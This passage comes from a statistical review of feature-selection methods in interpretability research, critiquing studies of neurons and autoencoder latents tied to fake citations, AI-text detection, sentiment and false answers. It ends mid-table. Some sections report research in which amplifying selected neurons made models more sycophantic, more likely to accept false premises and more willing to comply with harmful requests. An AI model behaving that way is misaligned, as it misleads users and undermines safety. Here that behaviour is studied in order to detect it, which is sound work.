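*Where Fake Citations Are Made* applied stability selection to language models. The team had Qwen2.5-32B list references on 50 computer science topics and checked five fields of each reference: title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a publication's permanent identifier). For each field, they fitted an elastic-net logistic regression that predicted errors from the CETT scores of 1,769,472 neurons. They repeated this on 20 resamples of half the data and kept the neurons selected in more than 60% of them. Of these, they kept only the neurons whose higher scores were associated with more errors, which left between 30 (for DOI) and 224 (for title).

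The team cites Meinshausen and Bühlmann's bound and describes it as "well below one". With π = 0.6, the bound is

$$\frac{q^2}{0.2\times 1{,}769{,}472}=\frac{q^2}{353{,}894},$$

which is below one only if the regression selects fewer than about 595 neurons per resample. The paper doesn't report $q$. If $q$ were 2,000, the bound would be 11 false neurons, and if it were 10,000, the bound would be 283, more than the procedure kept for any field. A minimum for $q$ follows from the results. Each of the 224 title neurons was selected in at least 13 of the 20 resamples, so $q$ was at least 146 for that field. The claim may well be true. The team could settle it by adding up the selection frequencies of all neurons, which is how Shah and Samworth estimate $q$.

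Twenty resamples are also rather few. A neuron that the regression would select in half of all possible resamples has a 13% chance of passing the threshold, and one that it would select in 70% has a 23% chance of failing. Ten complementary pairs would have required the same number of regressions and met the sampling conditions of Shah and Samworth's theorem.

Exchangeability is implausible because only some irrelevant neurons closely track relevant ones, so their chances of selection can't all be equal. The observations aren't independent either. Each topic appeared in 24 prompts, one for each combination of eight citation styles and three list lengths, and the model probably produced many of the same references repeatedly. If the resampling drew individual references, any two halves contained the same topics. A neuron that responds to a topic that has many errors could then be selected from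 both halves for the same accidental reason, but the proof assumes that the halves are independent. Drawing whole topics would avoid this.

As a further check, the team randomly permuted the labels and repeated the procedure, and no neuron passed the threshold. This tests whether the procedure selects neurons when none are associated with errors, but it can't test whether the neurons selected with the real labels are the right ones. Permuting the labels removes the associations that make one neuron a convincing substitute for another. In the worked example, $x_3$ passes nearly every time with the real response, but it would rarely pass with a permuted response because all three predictors would then be irrelevant.

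The team therefore also set the activations of the selected neurons to zero or multiplied them by four, and compared the results with setting randomly chosen neurons to zero. The table shows the percentage of references in which the targeted field was correct.

| Field | Neurons | No change | Selected neurons at zero | Random neurons at zero | Selected neurons × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
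| Authors | 78 | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Year | 129 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 | 27.7 |
| Venue | 51 | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 31.6 |
| DOI | 30 | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 | 38.1 |

Suppressing the selected neurons improved titles and authors by about six points, left DOIs almost unchanged, and made years and venues worse. For venues it did no better than suppressing random neurons. The team suggests that the venue neurons are correct but too spread out for complete suppression to work. A simpler explanation is that they don't cause venue errors. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so a difference between two conditions could easily be off by six or seven points, which is as large as the improvements.

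The method looks better when compared with suppressing random neurons, because suppressing the selected neurons gave higher accuracy in four of the five fields. But suppressing random neurons lowered title accuracy by 16 points, which is surprising when at most about one neuron in 8,000 was switched off. Until someone explains that drop, the unmodified model is the safer comparison.

Amplification had much larger effects, and accuracy fell in all five targeted fields. However, the team didn't amplify random neurons for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from general damage to the model. Amplifying the title neurons fourfold also reduced author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%, which looks more like general damage than an effect specific to titles. The DOI neurons are better evidence of a specific effect, because amplifying them lowered DOI accuracy by 16.5 points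 while accuracy on years and venues rose.

### Neurons that detect AI-written text

Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, used a softer version of the method. They ran each text through BERT, an older language model that encodes text rather than generating it. They took the vector at a special token at the start of the text from each of 12 layers, and treated all 9,216 coordinates (768 per layer) as neurons. These are residual-stream coordinates, unlike the feed-forward neurons in the citation study. For each of six AI models, they then used lasso-penalised logistic regression to separate human texts from that model's texts, with 7,500 texts each.

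For each AI model, they ran five-fold cross-validation three times and kept the neurons that the lasso selected in at least 12 of the 15 fits. This left 45 to 62 neurons per model. The average Jaccard overlap between the lists from two fits was 0.67 to 0.76, depending on the model, whereas random lists of this size would overlap by about 0.004.

These lists came from training sets that shared much of their data. Two training sets from one five-fold split share 75% of their texts, and two from different splits share 80% on average. Two random half-samples share 50%, and complementary halves share none. Gene lists also overlapped much more when the samples shared patients. The 80% threshold is therefore less strict than it sounds, and the bound on false selections doesn't apply.

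Blicharz and Grunwald also chose λ and the number of texts to make the lists as stable as possible. The overlap between lists rose from 0.46–0.62 with 2,000 texts to 0.68–0.75 with 7,500. Some of this increase must come from shared texts, because they drew from a pool of about 10,000, so two draws of 2,000 share about 20% of their texts and two draws of 7,500 share about 75%. Still, lists from mostly different samples overlapped by around 0.5, far more than the 0.10 that Ein-Dor and colleagues found for gene signatures when they imitated independent groups.

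A stable list can still depend on the selection rule. Blicharz and Grunwald compared the lasso with a rule that scores each neuron separately by how well it distinguishes AI texts from human ones. The Jaccard overlap between the two rules was only 0.05 to 0.19, and they conclude that the rules select largely different neurons. But the lists differ greatly in length, which limits how high the Jaccard overlap can be. The number of shared neurons, estimated from the averages they report, gives a different impression of the overlap.

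| AI model | Lasso | Single-neuron rule | Jaccard overlap | Shared neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74 | 491 | 0.13 | about 64 |
| GPT-2 | 85 | 86 | 0.10 | about 15 |
| MPT | 61 | 784 | 0.05 | about 43 |
| Mistral | 58 | 238 | 0.15 | about 38 |
| LLaMA | 64 | 308 | 0.14 | about 45 |
| Cohere | 72 | 38 | 0.19 | about 17 |

For GPT-4, MPT, Mistral and LLaMA, roughly two-thirds or more of the lasso's neurons are also on the longer list. Hundreds of neurons distinguish the texts well individually, and the lasso consistently selects a few dozen of them. For GPT-2, the rules select largely different neurons: the lists are equally long and share about 15.

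Ablation suggests the same redundancy. A probe that used only the stable neurons classified between 86.5% and 97.2% of texts correctly. But when Blicharz and Grunwald replaced the lasso's selected neurons with their average values in a probe trained on all 9,216 neurons, the probe's accuracy fell by at most 0.11 percentage points for five of the AI models and by 1.06 points for Cohere. The selected neurons are enough for good detection, but the full probe works almost as well without them, much as Efron's classifier could work without its 348 genes.

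They also replaced the selected neurons' values for human texts with their values for AI texts. This changed the probe's classification of 1.1% to 8.2% of the human texts, at least ten times as often as replacing the values of the same number of random neurons. Both experiments changed only the probe's inputs, after BERT had finished its computation, so they show which neurons influence the probe but can't show whether BERT itself uses them, although the researchers describe the second result as evidence of a causal role.

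The lists also changed with the source of the AI text. No neuron was stable for both GPT-4 and GPT-2 text, and the highest overlap between the lists for any two AI models was 0.24. Resampling texts from one AI model can't reveal this instability.

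## Controlling false discoveries among autoencoder latents

Stability selection limits the expected number of false selections. For a long list, an analyst may prefer to limit the share of selections that are false, since ten false latents do less harm among 200 than among 20. The false discovery rate is the average of this share over repetitions of the study. Standard procedures could control this rate if every predictor had a valid p-value, but the usual p-values are not valid for predictors the lasso has already selected.

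### P-values after selection

A p-value is the probability that an irrelevant predictor would give an estimate at least as large in magnitude as the observed one. The usual calculation assumes that the analyst chose the predictor before seeing the data. Suppose an autoencoder has 32,768 uncorrelated latents, none of them relevant, and λ equals two standard errors. The lasso then selects the roughly 1,490 latents whose least-squares estimates exceed two standard errors in magnitude, and all of them have p-values below 0.05 because the lasso has discarded the rest.

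Sample splitting avoids this by selecting latents on one half of the data and computing p-values on the other. Each step therefore uses only half the data, and the final list of latents can change depending on the split.

Another fix uses all the data but adjusts the p-values for the selection. An adjusted p-value measures how unusual an estimate is among those large enough to be selected. In the example, an estimate of 2.5 standard errors has an ordinary p-value of 0.012. The probability of exceeding two standard errors is 0.046, so the adjusted p-value is 0.012/0.046, or about 0.27. An estimate of four standard errors still has an adjusted p-value of 0.001. The same idea applies to correlated predictors, but the calculation is harder.

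Both repairs test coefficients in a model that contains only the selected predictors. In the earlier example, the lasso selects only the irrelevant $x_3$ when λ is between 2.1 and 3.6. In a regression on $x_3$ alone, the true coefficient is 3.6, so $x_3$ would be significant under both repairs. This is correct for that regression, but the analyst wouldn't learn from it that $x_3$ adds nothing once $x_1$ and $x_2$ are known.

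The debiased lasso tests each coefficient in the full model instead. It corrects the lasso estimate for shrinkage:

$$\hat\beta^{\text{debiased}}=\hat\beta+\tfrac1n\,M X^\top(y-X\hat\beta),$$

where $M$ approximates the inverse of the predictors' correlation matrix. With a single predictor, $M$ is 1 and the second term is λ, so the correction restores the least-squares estimate. With many predictors, the corrected estimates are approximately normal and give p-values, but only if the support is very sparse. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, note that the number of relevant predictors usually has to be small compared with $\sqrt n/\log p$. For 4,096 sentences and 32,768 latents, that ratio is about six. They add that p-values of this kind can be far off in realistic samples.

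### Knockoffs

Knockoffs control the false discovery rate without p-values. In *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, Barber and Candès (2014) proposed giving every predictor an artificial copy, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other predictors but carries no extra information about the response. The method selects a real predictor only if it scores clearly higher than its knockoff.

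The rivals must satisfy the swap property. If one exchanges any set of predictors with their knockoffs, the joint distribution of all the columns must stay the same. The analyst must also construct the knockoffs without looking at the response. For Gaussian predictors with covariance matrix Σ, it is enough that

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\tilde x_j,\tilde x_k)=\Sigma_{jk},\qquad \operatorname{Cov}(x_j,\tilde x_k)=\Sigma_{jk}\ \ (j\ne k),\qquad \operatorname{Cov}(x_j,\tilde x_j)=\Sigma_{jj}-s_j,$$

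and that the means match. A larger $s_j$ makes the knockoff less like the original and so makes a relevant predictor easier to detect, but the correlations among the predictors limit how large it can be.

The analyst then runs one lasso on all $2p$ columns and compares each predictor's coefficient with its knockoff's:

$$W_j=|\hat\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|.$$

A large positive $W_j$ is evidence that predictor $j$ is relevant. If it is irrelevant, it and its knockoff are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. Candès and colleagues prove that the signs for irrelevant predictors behave like independent coin flips, whatever the sizes of the statistics. The number of irrelevant predictors above a threshold $t$ should therefore be about the same as the number below $-t$. The analyst can't count the former but can count all statistics below $-t$, and uses this as an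 estimate. The "knockoff+" rule tries each nonzero $|W_j|$ as a threshold $t$ and sets $T$ to the smallest one for which

$$1+N_-(t)\le q\,N_+(t),$$

where $N_+(t)$ is the number of statistics at or above $t$, $N_-(t)$ is the number at or below $-t$, and $q$ is the target false discovery rate. It selects every predictor with $W_j\ge T$, or nothing if no $t$ qualifies. Because of the extra 1, a target of 10% requires at least ten selections. The rule could never report a concept that only five latents represent.

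In the worked example, the knockoff of $x_3$ also has a correlation of 0.6 with $x_1$ and with $x_2$. It is as good a stand-in for them as $x_3$ is, so $x_3$ has no systematic advantage in the comparison, even if the lasso gives it a nonzero coefficient. The irrepresentable condition doesn't have to hold, and the analyst may choose λ by cross-validation, as long as the choice treats predictors and knockoffs alike.

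Shuffled copies don't work as knockoffs. Shuffling the rows of the whole table preserves the correlations among the copies but breaks their correlations with the real predictors. A shuffled $x_3$ can't act as a proxy for $x_1$ or $x_2$, so the real $x_3$ easily scores higher. Barber and Candès simulated 300 observations of 100 predictors, 30 of them relevant, with a correlation of 0.3 between any two. With a target false discovery rate of 20%, proper knockoffs gave a rate of 12.3% and shuffled copies gave 45.6%.

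Barber and Candès assumed a linear model with Gaussian noise and more observations than predictors. Candès and colleagues removed these assumptions with "model-X" knockoffs, which allow any number of predictors and any relationship between predictors and response, but require the analyst to know the joint distribution of the predictors. This trade-off is favourable for interpretability, because researchers can estimate that distribution from as much unlabelled text as their budget allows.

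Model-X knockoffs test for conditional association, the second standard described at the start. By this standard, a predictor is irrelevant if it adds no information about the response once all the others are known. Redundant predictors, such as two neurons that always fire together, therefore all count as irrelevant. Candès and colleagues give the example of two independent predictors, a third equal to their difference, and a response that depends on the sum of the first two. Any two of the three predictors determine the other, so all three count as irrelevant, even though together they predict the response. If the third contains even a little independent noise, the first two become relevant.

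### 129 latents for sentiment

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied model-X knockoffs to the 32,768 latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on the output of the fourth layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The response was whether a movie review was positive or negative, with 4,096 labelled examples. *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (Liao, Shi and Xie, 2026) instead uses knockoffs to choose a network's inputs.

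Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, drew Gaussian knockoffs for them, and fitted a lasso-penalised logistic regression to all 1,024 columns. Choosing the latents this way doesn't use the labels, so it doesn't harm the error rate. With a 10% target, knockoff+ set the threshold at 0.158 and selected 129 latents. The target requires $1+N_-$ to be at most a tenth of 129, so at most 11 of the 512 latents had a statistic of −0.158 or below. A 129-to-11 imbalance would be very unlikely if all the latents were irrelevant and the knockoffs valid, so this is good evidence that some of these latents predict sentiment.

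The paper also concludes that about 25% of the latents carry real information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. Knockoffs limit false selections but not omissions, so they can't show that the unselected latents are irrelevant. The reported numbers are also evidence against that claim. Of the 512 statistics, 332 were positive, so at most 180 were negative. Irrelevant latents should produce positive and negative statistics equally often, so the surplus of at least 152 positive statistics, give or take about 20 for chance, should come from relevant latents. That is about 30% of the latents, and it is a low estimate because relevant latents with negative statistics reduce the surplus.

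Redundant latents can also fail the test without being noise. If two latents both respond to praise for the acting, each adds little once the other is known. The result depends on which latents are in the table. Selecting a latent from 512 shows only that it adds something to the other 511. All 32,768 latents are functions of the same, much shorter activation vector, so if they were all tested together, perhaps hardly any single latent would add anything to the rest.

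Irrelevant latents should lose to their knockoffs half the time, which makes their statistics negative, and the threshold relies on this to estimate the number of false selections. A few clearly negative values are therefore expected among hundreds of latents, but Enkhbayar interprets the most negative ones, which go down to −0.445, as a sign of "misleading" latents whose knockoffs provide a more useful signal.

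The paper also cites the gap between selected and rejected latents. The selected latents' average statistic was 5.4 times the average size of the rejected latents' statistics, and the standardised difference between the groups, Cohen's $d$, was 1.79. Sorting numbers by size and cutting the list always creates such a gap. Selecting the top quarter of draws from normally distributed noise gives a ratio of about 2.0 and a Cohen's $d$ of about 2.7, which is higher than the paper's $d$.

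The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% is weak support too, because Enkhbayar measured it on the training data. According to the figure caption, the classifier used only the selected latents, but according to the main text, it used all 1,024 columns. An unpenalised linear classifier given 1,024 columns of pure noise would get about 72% of 4,096 balanced training examples right.

### Gaussian knockoffs for sparse latents

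The paper states that the guarantee holds without assuming normality, but that is true only if the knockoffs match the real distribution of the latents. A latent is exactly zero whenever it is inactive, while a Gaussian knockoff is almost never exactly zero and can be negative. The two columns are therefore easy to tell apart, and the swap property fails. The mismatch is large for one of the ten highest-ranked latents, which was active on only 5% of the examples. It is smaller, but still present, for several other top latents that were active on about two-thirds of the examples.

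Candès and colleagues report preliminary evidence that knockoffs tolerate some error in the assumed distribution. Enkhbayar didn't test whether that holds for these latents, so the true false discovery rate could be above or below 10%. Even perfect knockoffs would only keep the average proportion of false discoveries over many repetitions at or below 10%, which doesn't support the paper's suggestion that a researcher could report that at most 10% of these 129 discoveries are false.

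Correlation among the latents also reduces power. Enkhbayar used the same $s$ for every latent, with an upper limit of twice the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. One pair of near-duplicate latents makes that eigenvalue tiny, which makes all 512 knockoffs near-copies of their originals. One latent with very little variance has the same effect, because the printed algorithm doesn't standardise the latents. If $s$ were 0.02, a latent with a variance of 1 would have a correlation of 0.98 with its knockoff, and it would be hard to distinguish the two with the lasso. Enkhbayar doesn't report $s$. The knockoffs can't have been useless, since 129 latents passed, but more would probably have passed if the knockoffs had been less similar to their originals.

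A better-matched test would generate knockoffs in two steps, first sampling whether each latent is active and then how strongly. The researcher could fit this model to millions of unlabelled sentences, then check the swap property by training a classifier to distinguish the original tables from tables in which some columns have been swapped with their knockoffs. If the classifier does better than guessing, the knockoffs are wrong. Choosing a separate $s_j$ for each standardised latent would recover some power. Near-duplicates could be tested as groups, and *A Prototype Knockoff Filter for Group Selection with FDR Control* (2017) offers a version of the method for this.

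The most useful check may be the simulation suggested earlier for neurons, with artificial labels generated from randomly chosen real latents. It would show how many false selections and omissions the whole procedure makes. Repeating the real analysis with new knockoffs would also help. Enkhbayar used a single random seed, and since the knockoffs are random, another seed would give a somewhat different list. (None of this tests whether the same latents would appear if the autoencoder itself were retrained.)

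### A lasso for every latent

Researchers can study redundancy among latents without labels. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) adapts the graph method of Meinshausen and Bühlmann, which runs one lasso for each variable. With tens of thousands of latents, this means as many regressions, so the method first screens for latents that are active together. It then repeats the lassos on resampled data and compares the links it finds with those in null data, where no real dependence exists.

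The study applied this to Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, using text from FineWeb, a set of web pages, and WMDP-bio, a set from a benchmark on hazardous biological knowledge. The graphs had few links, changed little under resampling and divided into modules, and many neighbouring latents had related meanings. Some of the structure appeared in both sets of text and some in only one. Neither the angles between the latents' directions nor their raw correlations explained the links well, so the regressions revealed structure that these simpler measures would have missed.

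Here the statistical checks were part of the method from the start, which is still unusual in interpretability. How much they prove depends on how the null data are made. Shuffling each latent separately, for example, would have the same weakness as permuting the labels in the citation study, because it would show how many links arise when all latents are unrelated, but not how many false links arise when latents are related only through others. Suppose a latent for Paris and one for the euro are active together only because both accompany a latent for France. If the irrepresentable condition fails, the lasso may link Paris directly to the euro in nearly every resample. It would almost never do so in shuffled data, so the false link would pass both checks. Artificial latents with a known graph and realistic correlations would be a harder test.

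### Latents as hypotheses

Researchers also select latents to learn about the texts rather than the network. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked questions such as what makes a headline attract clicks. They used a standard embedding model to convert each text into a vector of 1,536 numbers, trained a TopK autoencoder on these vectors, and used a lasso to select the latents that predicted the response. A language model then read texts that activate each selected latent and described what they have in common. These descriptions served as hypotheses, for example that headlines mentioning surprise or shock get more clicks and that headlines asking the reader a question get fewer.

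This adds a step at which errors can enter, because a description may not match its latent. Movva and colleagues bound the damage. Let $Z$ indicate whether the latent is active and $\hat Z$ whether the text fits the description, and let the response $Y$ lie between 0 and 1. The separation $S(Z)$ is the absolute difference in the average of $Y$ between texts with and without $Z$, and $S(\hat Z)$ is the same for the description. They prove that

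$$|S(\hat Z)-S(Z)|\le\frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\,\text{recall})}{\min\big(\Pr[Z=0],\,\Pr[\hat Z=0]\big)},$$

where precision and recall measure how well the latent and the description agree. If a latent has a separation of 0.30, precision and recall are both 0.9, and each is present in 5% of texts, the description's separation is at least 0.19.

On headlines, congressional speeches and restaurant reviews, 45 of the method's 60 hypotheses were significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods. A hypothesis in words is easy to test on texts not used in the selection, which is a form of sample splitting. The lasso's arbitrary choice between near-duplicate latents also does little harm here, because the description of either would be a valid hypothesis. So the method can work well without recovering the support. But the 45 significant results don't show that the lasso found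 all the relevant latents, or that surprise itself causes the clicks.

Two later works add statistical controls. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) selects latents that still predict the response after accounting for variables the researcher names. With political speeches, this could separate how the parties talk from what they talk about. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues for generating many hypotheses and testing them all using methods designed for many simultaneous tests.

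### Latents as probes

Latents have done less well when the concept is known in advance and the goal is to detect it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) used 113 yes-or-no datasets to train probes on activations from the language model Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they took the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to them. They compared this with five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression with a ridge penalty.

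To avoid favouring latents by trying many versions, they simulated a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data. When latent probes were among the options, the practitioner picked them for 14 of 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Latents also didn't help on average when data were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

These comparisons measure prediction. The latents are computed from the activations, so they can't contain more information about the label than the activations do, and the autoencoder loses some of that information. A latent probe can therefore predict worse than an ordinary probe even if it uses exactly the right latents. Peng, Movva and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Position*, where they argue that autoencoders may be poor tools for acting on known concepts but good tools for discovering unknown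 ones.

Kantamneni and colleagues' results for individual latents are more relevant to selection. They scored each latent by its AUC, the ranking measure Haury and colleagues used for gene lists, on which guessing scores 0.5. For identifying headlines from the Obama years, the best latent scored 0.78 but seemed to respond to strings of numbers. For telling AI-written text from human text, a latent that fires mainly on punctuation scored 0.82. It was detecting a flaw in the dataset, where AI texts more often ended in a full stop and human texts in a space. Ordinary logistic regression could reveal the same flaw, but only after the team ran the classifier on millions of other tokens to see what it responded to.

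No method for controlling false discoveries would reliably exclude the punctuation latent, because it does predict the label in that dataset. If no other latent carries the same information, a perfect knockoff test with enough data should select it. Knockoffs can exclude only associations that come from chance or from other predictors in the table, although Enkhbayar presents them as a way to separate real computational patterns from spurious correlations. Detecting this flaw in the dataset requires other data in which punctuation does not predict the label.

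New data can also show that a relevant latent is too narrow. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the same sentences because it doesn't respond to the French phrase.

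## Choosing neurons with sparse probes

A probe that uses three neurons is easier to study than one that uses ten thousand, even if it is slightly less accurate. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limited each probe to $k$ neurons and varied $k$. They trained these probes for more than 100 concepts on seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. If a single neuron is enough to detect French text, that neuron is a good place to start studying how the network handles French.

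### Selection rules

There are more than nine trillion ways to choose five neurons out of 1,024, too many to try them all, so Gurnee and colleagues compared several shortcuts. The simplest scores each neuron by how much its average activation differs between inputs with the concept and inputs without it. Mutual information also scores neurons one at a time, but can pick up nonlinear relationships. A third shortcut fits a lasso-penalised logistic regression and keeps the $k$ neurons with the largest coefficients. After each selection, the researchers fitted a new logistic regression to the chosen neurons, much like the least-squares refit that corrects the lasso's shrinkage.

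They also used optimal sparse probing, a form of best subset selection. The algorithm fits a probe to one set of neurons and uses the result to compute a lower bound on the loss of every other set. It then moves to the set with the lowest bound. It stops when no bound is below the best loss it has found, which proves that the set with that loss is the best one on the training data. The method is practical only for small $k$.

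The table shows average F1 scores on held-out data. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases that the probe detects, and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Selection rule | $k$ = 1 | $k$ = 3 | $k$ = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference in means | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.886 | 32 |
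| Lasso penalty | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53 |

The optimal method did best for sets of two to five neurons, but only slightly, and the lasso did better for larger sets. The lasso could do better because the optimal method searched only the 50 neurons with the largest difference in means, while the other methods chose from 1,024. The search also often hit its one-minute limit. Even a completed search shows only that no other set of candidates has a lower training loss. When neurons are correlated, another set is usually almost as good.

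All the deliberate rules score within about two points of each other, so these scores are weak evidence of which rule finds the right neurons. Even eight random neurons reach 0.755, partly because Gurnee and colleagues had filtered the candidates by difference in means and reported the best layer for each concept.

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" cautions that a sparse probe gives limited insight into causes and may pick up accidental patterns in the dataset. A probe can also miss important neurons that are redundant in that dataset, so the paper suggests removing the selected neurons and selecting again, as Efron did with genes. If a probe needs several neurons, the neurons may share one concept or each detect part of it. A probe for athletes, for instance, found separate neurons for different sports. Even a high score can mislead. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific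 papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest came from section headings.

### Good rankings and good classifiers

Researchers often judge a ranking of neurons by training a classifier on the top few and measuring its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, point out that this accuracy depends on the classifier as well as the ranking. They tested three rankings: one from the elastic-net classifier of Dalvi and colleagues, one from a classifier that assumes normally distributed activations, and one based on difference in means. They paired each ranking with both classifiers.

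They did this for 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in multilingual BERT, treating the 768 coordinates of a word's vector as neurons. In more than half of the combinations, one classifier did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking. For small sets of neurons, the linear classifier was also more accurate with those the Gaussian method chose than with its own. A fair comparison of rankings therefore needs the same classifier for all of them.

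Their second point is that a network may contain information that it doesn't use. To test whether information was used, they changed the top-ranked neurons and checked whether the model's output changed in the intended way, for example from the masculine to the feminine form of a Spanish word. The difference in means was usually the weakest ranking for probing, but in multilingual BERT it was the best at finding neurons that changed the output as intended. It was also the most consistent across languages. Its top 100 neurons for grammatical number in Spanish and its top 100 in French had 70 in common, compared with 13 expected by chance. In the gene studies, simple scores that rate each gene separately also gave the most stable lists.

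The results depended heavily on how Antverg and Belinkov changed the neurons. When they set 50 neurons to zero to change Spanish gender, only 1% of the model's word predictions became wrong. When they instead shifted the same neurons towards their average values for the other gender, 49% became wrong, and 37% of all predictions were the right word with the wrong gender. A network may therefore still use a neuron even if setting it to zero has no effect.

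### Neurons that predict false answers

Gurnee and colleagues hoped to find a neuron for falsehood, but their sparse probes were poor at telling true factual statements from false ones. Accuracy kept rising until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90%. The researchers suspect that the probe detected unexpected endings rather than falsehood.

Gao and colleagues studied the model's own answers instead of statements given to it, and reported that a very small set of neurons, which they call H-Neurons, predicts whether an answer is false. Their lasso-penalised classifier kept between 0.01 and 0.35 neurons per thousand. It kept about 35 neurons in Gemma 3 4B and about nine in Llama 3.1 8B. They also trained classifiers on equally many random neurons. The table shows the accuracy of both in percent, with random neurons in brackets. They selected all the H-Neurons using TriviaQA,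 a set of trivia questions. NQ-Open contains questions that people typed into a search engine, BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and NonExist contains questions about invented things.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | NonExist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
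| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The selected neurons did better than random ones in 23 of the 24 comparisons, usually by 7 to 20 points. This is a much clearer advantage than most gene signatures had over random sets. The exception is Llama 3.1 8B on NonExist, which asks about invented things. There the selected neurons scored 7.5 points below the random ones, although Gao and colleagues write that H-Neurons did better in every setting. The high scores on NonExist are also hard to interpret, because the only correct response to a question about an invented medicine is to say that one doesn't know it, so a classifier can do well by distinguishing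 answers from refusals.

Their labels count only the answer tokens of false responses as positive, in order to exclude neurons that respond to answers in general. But the classifier may still have selected such neurons, which have nothing to do with falsehood. A neuron that was active on every answer token, true or false, and on no other tokens would have a correlation of 0.58 with this label. So would a neuron that was active throughout every false response and never in a true one. The sum of the two would identify the positive tokens exactly, so a linear classifier could well select both. If the list does contain neurons that mark answers, amplifying them might only make a model more likely to answer.

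Gao and colleagues also chose the penalty strength by maximising the sum of the classifier's held-out accuracy and the model's own accuracy on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. This is sensible if the goal is to find neurons that can be suppressed safely. But good performance on TriviaQA after suppression is then not independent evidence about the neurons, because it was used to select them.

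### The positive-weight rule

Gao and colleagues kept only the neurons with positive coefficients, reasoning that their activity rises with false answers. But a positive coefficient doesn't guarantee this when neurons are correlated. Suppose the response is $-2x_1+x_2$ and the two neurons have a correlation of 0.8. The second neuron's coefficient is 1, but its covariance with the response is 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. It tends to be less active when the response is high, yet the lasso still gives it a positive coefficient if λ is small enough. A researcher can detect such cases by checking each neuron's own correlation with the label.

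Other papers have adopted the rule, including *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, which applied it after stability selection. *CANS* (2026), a study of steering language models through their neurons, uses the H-Neurons method as a baseline. It copies both the rule and the practice of choosing the penalty by classification and intervention together, which gave 68 neurons for a Llama 3.1 model. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a lasso-penalised classifier to choose neurons associated with repetition or with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. It bases its main analysis on the neurons with positive weights and keeps the negative ones for controls. It then studies how further training changes the pattern of activity in the selected neurons. If a study like this reran the selection on the retrained model, the pattern could appear to move merely because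 the lasso picked a different neuron from a correlated group.

### Turning the neurons up and down

Gao and colleagues rescaled the activations of the H-Neurons and measured how often the model accepted a false premise, followed misleading text in the prompt, gave up a correct answer when the user doubted it, and complied with harmful requests. All four generally became more common as the scaling factor rose, and smaller models reacted more strongly. The increase was not always steady. Gemma 3 4B, for instance, first became more likely to give in to a doubting user and then less likely as the factor rose further. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety.

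Four different behaviours moved in the same direction, which is good evidence that the selected neurons affect the model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that they differ from other neurons in this respect, because the main results don't include the same experiment with random neurons. Tripling the activations of any neurons could damage a model, and a damaged model might also be worse at spotting false premises or refusing harmful requests.

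### An audit in five steps

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues tested the H-Neurons claims with five diagnostics taken largely from the statistics of correlated predictors. They used Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model, with 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open. They labelled whole responses instead of separate groups of tokens, fixed the penalty in advance and kept every neuron with a nonzero coefficient. The resulting lists contained only two to nine of the 348,160 neurons. The audit therefore tests a method similar to the original but not identical to it.

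Detection replicated. The table shows the AUROC, the same ranking measure as the AUC used for latents and genes, on which guessing scores 0.5.

| Dataset | Gemma 3 4B | Neurons | MedGemma 4B | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
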